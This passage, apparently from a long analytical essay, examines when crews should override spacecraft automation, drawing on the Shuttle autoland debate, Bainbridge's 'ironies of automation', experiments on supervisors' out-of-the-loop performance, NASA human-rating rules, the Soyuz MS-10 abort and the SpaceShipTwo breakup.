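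Lousma was speaking 28 years later, so the panel may well be right about the height. But his account of the speedbrakes is too specific to dismiss, and it fits the fast landing that followed. He adds that the training simulators had controlled the speedbrakes smoothly because their software differed from the orbiter's. He says he had no warning of the fault. He never thought the landing was unsafe.

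The panel blamed the awkward landing on the takeover, saying the pilot had trouble getting "into the loop". At 275 knots on a 1.5-degree path, an orbiter loses about 12 feet per second, so from 125 feet Lousma had only about ten seconds to get the feel of the controls and land. The nose reared up afterwards, while he was flying by hand, so that part of the landing is not evidence against the autopilot.

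Lousma also recalls that the software for the final flare and touchdown did not exist yet. It must have been written soon after, because NASA planned to test a complete automatic landing on mission 41F in 1984. After an engine failure stopped the previous mission's launch, NASA rearranged its flights and dropped the test. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, would not certify the system without such a test.

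A 1992 NASA lesson, reproduced in SpaceRef's *NASA Lessons Learned* (2003), recommended testing automatic landing until the wheels stopped. NASA prepared an automatic landing for STS-53, Discovery's mission of December 2–9, 1992 (NASA, *STS-53*), but cancelled that too. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected in its *Annual Report* (1993) that the system needed only minimal further analysis and a few design changes. NASA answered that it was confident in the system for emergencies and would take no extra risk to demonstrate it without a firm requirement. It added that it had never demonstrated its most difficult launch aborts either.

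That comparison is weak because those aborts would have endangered a healthy crew, whereas an automatic landing in good weather, with a trained commander ready to take over, would have added much less risk.

### Arguments for and against

Lousma objected mainly that a pilot watching an automatic approach needs time to start flying it, and there is too little of it near the ground. An airliner's crew can climb away if the autopilot fails, but an orbiter's crew would have to take over and land. He thought nobody could reasonably certify an automatic landing system for such a craft.

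The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel drew a different conclusion from the same fact. Airlines may use a simple autopilot down to about 100 feet if it switches itself off safely after a fault and the pilot can then land or climb away. An autopilot that lands the aircraft must keep working after a fault. The orbiter would need this second kind, with an extremely low chance of failure through the end of rollout.

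The existing system fell short of this. The orbiter had three receivers for the microwave beam that guided it to the runway. The software could ignore one faulty receiver, but if the other two then disagreed, the crew would have to land by eye. Rockwell had already identified a fairly simple remedy.

The panel's position is stronger in principle, because a commander who misjudged the final flare could not climb away and try again either. Lousma's objection does show that a half-automatic landing, with a planned takeover at 125 feet, may be worse than a fully manual or fully automatic one. One way to reduce the difficulty, described in *Space Shuttle autoland design*, was to have the autopilot follow a path much like a pilot's. The early airline systems had flown accurate but unnatural paths, which tempted pilots to intervene.

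NASA had reason to be cautious about testing because it never had more than four orbiters able to reach space at one time, and losing one would have been a disaster even if the crew survived. But having so few orbiters was also a reason to have a working backup.

Manual landing took a lot of practice. Sim and colleagues report that pilots made about 600 practice landings in a modified Gulfstream jet before their first spaceflight, and that commanders usually made several thousand, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Lousma had made about 800 such approaches. Automatic landing would have saved only part of this training, since pilots would still have had to practise for its failures, and they would have had fewer real landings to keep up their skill.

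The panel's most persuasive argument for automation was pilot health. By the early 1990s NASA was planning longer missions, and weightlessness could impair a pilot's balance, depth perception or coordination. A pilot with slightly impaired judgement, unlike one who faints, may feel fine and decline help. The panel therefore suggested deciding beforehand when to land automatically, for instance by requiring it after any mission longer than ten days. NASA instead gave crews a landing simulator to use in orbit, and considered sending up fresh pilots to bring home orbiters that had stayed too long at a space station. The longest Shuttle mission, in 1996, lasted almost 18 days, and its crew landed by hand without trouble.

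### Buran and the empty orbiter

The Soviet Union had already landed a similar craft automatically. On November 15, 1988, its orbiter Buran circled the Earth twice with nobody aboard and landed on a runway at the Baikonur launch site in a strong crosswind. Soviet engineers had rehearsed automatic landings with a jet-powered copy of the craft, the kind of step-by-step testing that NASA's system never had. They also followed their usual practice of first flying a new spacecraft without a crew. NASA could not do this with the Shuttle because someone aboard had to operate some of the switches by hand.

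Buran flew only once, so its landing showed that the task was possible but provided little evidence about the risk. With 95% confidence, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The 133 manual landings, in which no orbiter was lost, rule out rates above about 2.2%. Some of those landings were poor. STS-37 landed extremely short in 1991, which did no harm because the orbiter came down on a lakebed.

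The record is good evidence that highly trained pilots could land the orbiter reliably, but no evidence that they did so better than a finished automatic system would have. NASA put far more effort into helping the pilots than into finishing that system. Later crews had a head-up display, improved runway lights and a drag parachute, all of which Lousma had landed without. As with Apollo's unused landing program, one reason automatic landing went untried was that it had no record.

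After Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, NASA had to plan for an orbiter too damaged to carry its crew home. The astronauts would wait on the International Space Station for a rescue flight while controllers tried to land the empty orbiter. The autopilot could steer it, but nobody would be aboard to lower the landing gear. Leaving that task to the crew had protected them from a software error that might lower the gear too early, which could have been fatal because the gear could not be raised again in flight.

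NASA's solution was a cable about 28 feet (8.5 metres) long. Before leaving the orbiter, the crew would have run it between the electronics below deck and the cockpit switches, so that ground controllers could lower the landing gear and do the other jobs the crew normally did by hand. The cable first flew in July 2006, and no crew ever had to connect it for a landing. If one had, the orbiter would have made its first fully automatic landing when it was already damaged, with nobody aboard to take over.

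## Experiments on people who supervise automation

When Jack Lousma took over the Space Shuttle from its autopilot in March 1982, he had about ten seconds to get the feel of the controls before landing. The Soyuz 15 crew had earlier watched an automatic docking go wrong and had not taken over in time. Psychologists call such operators "out of the loop" because they have only been watching and no longer know the situation well enough to take over. Experiments have since tried to measure how much this harms performance and to find what reduces the harm.

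### Bainbridge's argument

Writing mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in 1983 why designers should expect the problem. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include taking over when the automation fails. The operator therefore loses the routine work that kept them in practice but still has to handle emergencies, which need more skill than average.

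Physical skills fade without use, so an expert plant operator who has only been watching an automated process may control it like a beginner after taking over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

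Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. People who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A supervisor responding to a sudden failure must act without that preparation.

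Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.

Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to check the machine. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the designer may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for that decision. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot of the China Airlines 747 did two years after Bainbridge's paper.

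Her paper reports no experiment of its own. Some parts of its argument apply to spacecraft better than others. The half-hour limit matters more on a night shift at a power station than during the last few minutes of docking, where loss of skill and a poor grasp of the current situation are more relevant. The argument also doesn't imply that designers should automate less everywhere. One experiment she cites found that manual control was better when people had a single thing to control, but that an autopilot improved overall performance in a complex cockpit simulator.

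### Complacency and automation bias

Later researchers distinguished complacency, which is checking a reliable machine too little, from automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice in place of other evidence. Both come from trusting the machine too much, and both reduce the chance of recovering from a failure (r in the override model). They can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, or errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

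A long run without faults encourages complacency because the operator has not yet seen any benefit from checking. But it is hard to say how much checking is enough. A supervisor with several jobs should spend less time on a machine that hardly ever fails, and one purpose of automation is to free that time. Some operators whom experimenters record as complacent may therefore have divided their attention sensibly and happened to miss a rare fault.

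### Routine performance and recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined what happens as a machine takes over more of a task. It found that more automation helps while the machine works but does more harm when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

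Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step, or if it took on later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by measured result, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

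| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with automation | Chance of a result this strong if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.05% |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 3.1% |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 5.6% |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 4.9% |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The figures support Bainbridge's argument, but only the benefit during normal operation is well established. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which consider only a change in the predicted direction. Testing for a change in either direction would double the percentages in the last column, putting all but the first above the usual 5% limit. The awareness measure also included errors of omission and commission, so it partly measured performance.

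The results of individual experiments varied a lot. In one from 1995, an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules) helped people with a navigation task. After it failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide. Recovery became worse as the degree of automation rose, with a correlation of −0.84. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a control task and found, by contrast, that more automation made practically no difference to recovery and went with better awareness, although participants reported a higher workload.

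The researchers thought that the loss might depend on whether the machine chose the action. Six experiments compared systems that only helped people understand a situation with systems that also recommended or chose what to do. Moving from the first kind of system to the second had a correlation of −0.90 with recovery after a failure. This suggests that choosing actions themselves keeps people ready to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the correlation needs more support.

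### The dispute over expert operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments reveal little about skilled work. Only four used anyone other than students. Two of the four tested military personnel on tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, and the other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured recovery after a failure, and it found no effect of automation.

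They also doubt that real systems can be ranked this way. Several airlines began with policies that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately. A cockpit with only the automatic throttle on is not clearly more or less automated than one with only the autopilot on.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system without computer help and with three increasing degrees of it. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse and scored higher on situation awareness.

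Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve broke, but the computer system that helped the crew kept working, and a working system might well help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the awareness test covered which readings mattered, whereas an operator needs to know whether a particular valve is open or closed. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after a failure, and it had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

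The objection about the valve is the strongest, because only a failure of the automation itself tests the lumberjack effect. Soyuz 15 had such a failure when its automatic approach system miscalculated the distance, whereas on Gemini 8 a thruster broke. The small number of crews is a weaker objection, because it could explain why performance during failures did not change but not why awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They are right that the evidence on experts is thin, but their own experiment doesn't show that experts are immune to the effect.

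*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) reported results more favourable to automation. The highest level gave the lowest workload, in both normal and disrupted periods, and the most consistent performance across participants. A middle level might give much of the benefit at lower cost. A disruption to the work is again different from a failure of the automation, so these results are compatible with the lumberjack effect.

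*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting findings on drivers who supervise a partly automated car. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

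### Taking over during a simulated lunar landing

In 2008, Sim and colleagues noted that the arguments over whether to land people on the Moon automatically were still largely qualitative. NASA was then planning a new lander, Altair, and researchers began to test manual takeover in simulators.

*Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions* (2013) describes an experiment in which 13 people flew a simulated Altair lander in a stationary cockpit. After training, each flew 24 approaches that switched from full autopilot to one of three manual modes. In all three modes, the hand controller set how fast the craft turned, the computer held its attitude when the pilot let go, and a display showed the pilot how to steer. Half the approaches also required a change of landing point. The researchers were looking for "graceful" transitions, meaning ones that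 did not change accuracy, workload or awareness by an unacceptable amount.

Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017) built a computer model of the pilot and vehicle to help explain how attention, workload and awareness changed when pilots switched modes in a simulated lunar landing. While the autopilot flies, the pilot can scan all the instruments. Once the pilot starts to steer, the steering display needs constant attention, which leaves less for fuel, altitude and signs of a fault. The pilot may keep the craft on course but have outdated knowledge of everything else.

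Another lunar-lander simulation shows that measuring only landing accuracy can miss the benefit of adding images to a display. Pilots landed by hand within a metre of the centre of the site whether or not their display included a picture of the terrain. But when the experimenters introduced navigation failures without warning, pilots noticed them significantly better if the display included live images from infrared or laser sensors.

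Whether a pilot should take over also depends on how well the machine would have landed. Chua, Feigh and Braun (2010), in *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing*, extrapolated from experimental data to compare pilots with an automatic system. The pilots did as well or better in 18% of the relevant cases, but needed more fuel. The figure is only a rough guide because the cases were hypothetical. The result is evidence against having pilots take over every landing, as the Apollo commanders did. It is weaker evidence against letting them override a bad landing, because a pilot who usually chooses a worse site may still spot a boulder that the sensors missed.

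### Why better automation can weaken the human backup

The override model, with its failure rate p, recovery rate r and wrong-intervention rate q, shows how much Bainbridge's argument matters. If all losses are equally bad, the override reduces risk only if

r > q × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose the supervisor wrongly intervenes in 0.2% of good dockings. If the automation fails in 5% of dockings, the override is worthwhile as long as the supervisor recovers from about 4% of those failures. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the supervisor has to recover from about 40%, and at 0.2%, almost 100%. So as the automation improves, the supervisor must recover from a larger share of its failures, with less practice and less reason to pay attention.

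The table uses invented figures to compare a supervisor who stays in practice with one who does not.

| Per 10,000 dockings | p = 5%, r = 70% | p = 0.5%, r = 70% | p = 0.5%, r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation fails | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Person recovers | 350 | 35 | 15 |
| Wrong interventions | 19 | about 20 | about 20 |
| Losses with override | 169 | about 35 | about 55 |
| Losses without override | 500 | 50 | 50 |

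With the better machine, the practised supervisor still prevents about 15 losses, while the unpractised one adds about five. Recoveries fall from 350 to 15, much more than the tenfold drop in failures. The better machine with the unpractised supervisor still has only a third as many losses as the worse machine with the practised one. The fall in r is therefore no reason to keep an unreliable machine, but it is a reason to be wary when a manufacturer defends a system by saying that a human can always step in, because a person with the authority to step in may not use it in time or correctly.

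The experiments support only part of this calculation. The meta-analysis varied how much of the task the machine did, whereas p depends on how often the machine fails. The two are easy to confuse because engineers often improve them together. Trust may also reduce q, since a supervisor who rarely doubts the machine will rarely interrupt it without cause. If q halved to 0.1% in the last column, the override would prevent about 15 losses and cause only 10. Whether a better machine makes the override harmful therefore depends on whether r or q falls faster. The meta-analysis can't settle this because it did not measure wrong interventions while the automation was working.

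### Practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves from a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. This makes practice expensive, and she thought the most successful automated systems might need the most training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

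Practice also has limits that money can't remove. Nobody can rehearse a fault nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. The Soyuz 25 crew, who failed to recognise a docking port from an unfamiliar angle, needed that kind of training. Bainbridge saw a contradiction in teaching operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

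None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people by letting them experience a failure of the automation beforehand, so it is little help in judging how well such practice works. Earlier work had found that this training affects how people use automation. Better preparation might therefore reduce the loss that the meta-analysis found.

Another way to keep people alert is to give them more faults to find. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security instead inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and checks whether the screener reacts, which gives screeners practice without reducing their trust in the machine.

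### Keeping the person in the decision

If choosing actions keeps people ready to take over, designers could automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar arrangement with 12 professional pilots, who tracked a target, monitored instruments, and identified and fired at targets. In one condition, they did everything by hand. In another, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon, as a user may have to approve an AI agent's action. In a third, the computer also released the weapon.

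Tracking errors were highest when the pilots did everything themselves. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final decision than when the computer handled the targeting alone. A small part in the decision therefore seems to have kept them more alert while preserving some of the benefit of automation. This tested alertness during the task, though, and a pilot who responds quickly to an instrument may still struggle to take over when the targeting computer fails.

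Keeping a person in the decision can also add work without adding safety. Bainbridge reports an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Keeping a person involved is most promising when that person has time to decide and information the computer lacks. The Apollo commanders had both when they looked out the window for boulders, but an astronaut asked to approve every thruster firing would have neither.

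### Showing what the machine is doing

Supervisors can take over sooner if the automation is transparent, meaning that they can see what it is doing and why. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so that operators would not have to detect a gradual decline themselves.

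*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments with licensed crews in full nuclear control-room simulators. In the first two, displays that showed the activity of individual interlocks, controllers and automatic programs appeared to improve the crews' performance. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) also reported benefits from transparency when an air traffic control aid gave imperfect advice on keeping aircraft apart.

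The third nuclear experiment, in which the automation ran whole procedures and had its own displays, did not give the same clear support. That setup is closer to an autopilot flying a docking than a single valve controller with a display is, so designers of automated spacecraft can't assume that the benefits from the first two experiments will carry over.

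## Rules for crew override and the SpaceShipTwo accident, 2003 to 2023

NASA had given crews manual controls since Mercury, long before researchers measured how well people take over from automation. Between 1998 and 2008 it made this practice a written requirement. The rules also require a spacecraft to survive at least one mistake by its operators, because a crew that can override the automation can do so wrongly. SpaceShipTwo, a private rocket plane outside NASA's rules, had no protection against a pilot moving a particular lever too early. In 2014 it broke up after its co-pilot moved that lever about 13 seconds too early.

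### How the habit became a rule

Human rating is NASA's certification that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* (2011), a presentation on the history of the technical rules, compares a 1998 Johnson Space Center document with the agency-wide rules of 2003 (NPR 8705.2) and their 2005 and 2008 revisions.

| Year | Technical requirements | When the crew must be able to steer | Mistakes the craft must survive |
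|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 16 | In all phases of flight | None specified |
| 2003 | About 59 | On ascent, where structural, thermal and performance margins allow | Two human errors, or one error and one equipment failure |
| 2005 | About 51 | In all phases, if a person can stay within those margins without killing or disabling anyone | Two inadvertent actions, or one such action and one equipment failure |
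| 2008 | About 32 | In all phases, except in the atmospheric part of ascent if the margins remove the benefit | At least one inadvertent action |

NASA revised the rules again in 2017. In December 2023 it moved the technical requirements into a separate standard, *Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA-STD-8719.29), because it no longer allows technical requirements in its directives. The move changed none of the requirements, and the wording on steering is still the same as in 2008.

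The list grew shorter because NASA began to prescribe fewer features and ask for more analysis. The 2003 rules required independently written backup software for steering during ascent and entry. The Space Shuttle ran such software on a fifth computer, in case one software error stopped the other four. But engineers who wanted to launch a crewed space plane on existing commercial rockets pointed out that those rockets had no such backup, and argued that other methods could be as reliable. Later, NASA's Ares rocket team decided that the rocket's short flight did not justify a backup, while the Orion capsule team decided that a crewed spacecraft should have one. In 2008 NASA dropped the absolute requirement and asked only that a craft be able to limit the harm from dangerous software behaviour.

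### Why engineers argued about manual control

Manual control was one of a few subjects that always caused an argument, along with backups for failed equipment and crew escape. The underlying disagreement was over whether NASA should prescribe features that every craft must have or set a reliability target and let the designers choose how to meet it.

Engineers who preferred a target could cite features that added weight but little safety. Data from earlier rockets showed that a first backup improved reliability markedly but a second barely improved it. Manual steering during launch looked even less useful. The Saturn rockets and the Shuttle allowed it, but no crew used it, and a flight rule barred Shuttle crews from trying it in the first 90 seconds.

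NASA replied that nobody could validate the reliability calculations. Its own 1998 rules had required a probability above 0.99 that crews would return safely over the life of a program. NASA removed that figure in 2003 because engineers found it hard to quantify the conditions a crew would meet in a launch abort, and studies suggested that 99% was probably unachievable. A calculation also covers only the failures that someone thought to include, and a person with working controls may be able to deal with one that nobody listed.

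That is a good argument for manual control in orbit or during a landing, where a crew may have time to understand an unfamiliar fault, but a much weaker one for the first minutes of a launch. The rules have allowed for this difference since 2003, which suggests that the critics won the part of the argument where they had the best evidence.

### What the crew must be able to do

Three clauses of the 2023 standard divide control authority between the crew and the automation.

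Clause 4.4.1 requires that the crew be able to monitor, operate and control the craft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the craft that could do so. The crew does not need separate control of every component. For example, NASA says a person probably could not work the valves that meter propellant to an engine one by one, so a throttle that moves several together is enough.

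Under clause 4.4.2, the crew must be able to override "higher level software control and automation", such as an automatic abort or a change of mode, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event. On the Shuttle, for instance, an override that also switched off the computers' stabilising corrections could have left the pilots with a craft no human could fly.

Each program decides when an override would be too dangerous, since the clause does not list these cases. The program makes the decision with NASA's technical authorities, who are independent of the program's management, and records it in its certification plan. The default is to provide the override, so a designer who wants to leave it out has to justify the omission.

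Clause 4.5.1 goes further and requires that the crew be able to steer by bypassing the automatic guidance and commanding any flight path or attitude that the flight control system can produce, ideally through an independent control system. Choosing among options that the guidance computer offers does not count. The mode in which Apollo commanders landed would probably qualify, but nudging the computer's landing point would not, because it would not protect the crew against a guidance failure, as the clause is meant to do.

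The exception to 4.5.1 covers roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 km) of the launch. A rocket has to keep its path and attitude within tight limits there, or the forces and heat could destroy it. The crew normally get those limits only from the guidance system, and NASA reasons that manual control gains nothing if all they can do is follow its instructions by hand. This argument depends more on the crew's information than on their skill. Unlike an Apollo commander looking out for boulders, an astronaut in the lower atmosphere has little information that the guidance system lacks.

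Besides a control stick, the standard requires the crew to have displays, video or windows good enough to steer by, which Tsibliev lacked when he guided the Progress towards Mir. The craft's handling must also earn one of the top three ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to grade how hard a craft is to fly. NASA can waive individual requirements, as it did for Crew Dragon.

### The rule about mistakes

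Clause 4.3.3 requires the craft to tolerate at least one inadvertent action by anyone commanding it, including controllers on the ground, without a catastrophic event. Clause 4.3.4 extends this requirement to a craft on which one system has already failed. In the override model, the clauses on control prevent a missing switch from reducing r, the chance of recovery, to zero. The clauses on mistakes reduce the losses from wrong interventions, which occur with probability q.

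NASA narrowed this rule over the years. The 2003 version covered every kind of human error, including a failure to act. The astronauts' office objected that some of the resulting protections on the International Space Station were excessive and did little for safety. It argued that inadvertent actions were the main problem, and that guarding against other errors made a system complicated enough to cause new ones.

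The objection is reasonable, but the narrower wording may not cover an operator who deliberately gives the right command too early. NASA's definition of human error includes doing a prescribed action at the wrong time, so this would be an error, but it is debatable whether it would be "inadvertent". *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), which sets out NASA's later rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit, is clearer. It keeps the clause on inadvertent actions and adds one on human error in general. Designers must first try to prevent errors, then make them less likely and easier to correct, and then limit the damage.

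### Soyuz MS-10

The standard requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket during launch and to start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because waiting for a person would take too long. The crew and ground control must also be able to start an abort, since they will probably have data that the automatic system lacks.

The Russian launch of Soyuz MS-10 on October 11, 2018, showed why the machine needs this authority. The rocket, which was carrying Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague to the International Space Station, had four boosters around a central core. The boosters should drop away about two minutes into the flight (ESA, 2018). A sensor on each one opens a valve at the top, and the escaping gas helps the booster separate cleanly. On one booster, the sensor had bent by 6.75 degrees during assembly, and the valve stayed shut (Spacefacts, *Launch failures*).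 The booster slid down the core and ruptured a tank (Bergin, 2018, *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation*). The rocket then lost attitude control.

SAE International's *Soyuz MS-10 launch abort prompts investigation into booster anomaly* (2018) lists the most likely reasons for a Soyuz abort: a booster separating too early, low engine thrust, loss of pressure in a combustion chamber, and loss of guidance. The swinging of the damaged rocket probably triggered the MS-10 abort. The abort system pulled the capsule clear, and the two men landed 19 minutes and 49 seconds after launch. Kremer (2018) writes that the system reacted in a "split second", but this is a journalist's description, not a measurement.

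Steering could not have saved the rocket, because its tank had burst. A person could have helped only by ordering the same abort, after noticing and recognising the trouble. Mercury's engineers had left failures like this to the automatic system for the same reason. A false alarm would have ended the mission and put the crew through an emergency landing, which is tolerable if false alarms are rare.

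An automatic abort is still a last resort. NASA does not let designers count it as protection against a rocket failure, because it is used only after the failure has happened and may not work. The Soyuz abort system has a good record, though. NASA's 2023 standard mentions two Soyuz launch failures that the crews survived, but that passage is out of date. SAE International lists three, in 1975, 1983 and 2018.

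### SpaceShipTwo

Scaled Composites built SpaceShipTwo for Virgin Galactic, which planned to sell short trips to the edge of space. A carrier aircraft released it at about 46,000 feet, and a rocket motor then drove it almost straight up. For re-entry, the twin tail booms rotated upwards 60 degrees, so the craft fell belly first and slowed like a shuttlecock. Its engineers called this movable tail the feather. Locks held it down, and actuators raised and lowered it.

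The feather could destroy the craft by rising near the speed of sound while the motor was firing, or by staying down when the craft needed it for re-entry. The engineers had the co-pilot unlock the feather during the climb so that, if the lock jammed, the pilots could shut off the motor while the craft was still slow enough to land safely without the feather.

The pilots therefore had little time to unlock the feather. The Space Review's *A failure of foresight and oversight* reports that engineers thought unlocking was safe from Mach 1.2 (1.2 times the speed of sound) but chose Mach 1.4 as the unlocking speed to leave a margin. If the feather was still locked, a warning would appear at Mach 1.5, and the pilots had to abandon the climb at Mach 1.8.

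On October 31, 2014, Peter Siebold and his co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, flew SpaceShipTwo on its fourth powered flight. It was the first on which the co-pilot had to unlock the feather while the motor was firing. The cockpit recordings show the sequence of events.

| Seconds after the Mach 0.8 call | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alsbury calls out Mach 0.8, as planned |
| Under 0.5 | His hand moves to the unlocking handle |
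| 1.5 | He says "Unlocking" |
| 2.1 | The handle is in the unlocked position, at about Mach 0.82 |
| About 5 | The craft breaks up |
| About 15 | The craft would have reached Mach 1.4 |

The Planetary Society's *SpaceShipTwo Feathering System Prematurely Deployed before Fatal Breakup* (2014) says that raising the feather required a second lever, which neither pilot moved. That requirement should have kept one mistake from deploying the feather, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the actuators could not hold it down near the speed of sound. NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo* describes how, with the locks open, the forces on the tail pushed the feather up without any command. Alsbury died, and Siebold was thrown clear and came down by parachute, badly injured.

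### What the investigators found missing

Nobody knows why Alsbury unlocked early. Board member Robert Sumwalt said at the board's hearing that "nobody was better at procedures than him", Smithsonian Magazine reported. The climb left no time for a checklist, so Alsbury had memorised his three tasks, and he may have worried about missing the Mach 1.8 limit. He had last flown the craft under power 18 months earlier, and the simulator could not reproduce the vibration or the acceleration.

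Unlocking the feather early in the simulator also had no visible effect, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, so training did not show pilots that the mistake could be fatal. The pilots' handbook did not warn of the danger either. Pilots knew not to unlock early, but the investigators could not establish that they fully understood what would happen if they did.

Scaled had calculated that the risk of the feather moving by itself during the climb was within the company's limit of one failure in a million flights. Its analysis considered pilot error only when pilots were responding to another fault, so it left out the possibility that a pilot would unlock the feather early on a healthy craft. NASA had refused to rely on reliability figures alone because of this weakness. To keep the total risk within Scaled's limit, pilots would have had to unlock early less than once in a million flights,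 and a program on its fourth powered flight could not have had evidence of that.

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration noted that Scaled's application had not identified human or software error as a cause of hazards. It responded by granting a waiver that Scaled had not specifically requested, for reasons that included the company's training program and the remote test area.

NTSB staff first proposed a statement of probable cause that focused on the co-pilot. Christopher Hart, the chairman, wanted more emphasis on the company, Scaled. After a half-hour recess, the board agreed unanimously to begin with the company's "failure to consider and protect against the possibility" that one human error could be catastrophic. This was fairer than the Russian commission's verdict on the Mir collision, and more useful, because it identified something engineers could change. *Deadly SpaceShipTwo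 Crash Caused by Co-Pilot Error* (Malik, 2015) reports that by the hearing, nine months after the accident, engineers had developed a device to stop pilots unlocking the feather too early. The device blocks the handle below Mach 1.4, according to Physics Today's *SpaceShipTwo crashed because feathering system was released early*.

### When an interlock is better than trust

SpaceShipTwo's co-pilot had to push the handle sideways before pulling it down, so that nobody could unlock the feather by bumping it. This safeguard did not stop Alsbury, who moved the handle on purpose. The covers on the ATV's buttons would not stop an operator who wrongly believed that pressing one was right. An interlock could, because it responds to the state of the craft, whatever the operator believes.

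But an interlock can fail too, and block a command that the operator needs. Let e be the chance that the operator gives a fatal command too early, and b the share of those commands that the interlock stops. Let j be the chance that it wrongly blocks a correct command, and c the chance that going without that command ends in a loss. The interlock reduces the risk only if

e × b > j × c.

In the invented example below, the pilot unlocks early on 1 flight in 1,000. The interlock stops 99% of those errors but jams on 1 flight in 1,000.

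| Losses per 100,000 flights | No interlock | Interlock, c = 1% | Interlock, c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early commands | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| From wrongly blocked commands | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 2 | 101 |

The same device removes almost all the risk in one case and slightly increases it in the other, depending on whether the crew have a safe alternative when it jams. SpaceShipTwo's pilots could shut off the motor before Mach 1.8 and glide home, so c was probably small. Carpenter had no safe alternative when Mercury's interlock blocked his retrorockets, so he needed the bypass. Any interlock on an action that a crew cannot do without should have a bypass. Adding one to SpaceShipTwo's lock would have been a bad idea, because a hurried pilot could have used it to make the original mistake.

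An interlock also needs a condition that a sensor can measure and under which the command is always wrong. Speed worked for the feather, because no pilot had a good reason to unlock it at Mach 0.82. Apollo's computer could not have used any comparable measurement to determine whether Armstrong was right to fly past a crater. When the right action depends on something only the operator can see, a designer has to rely on the operator's judgement and can at most ask for confirmation.

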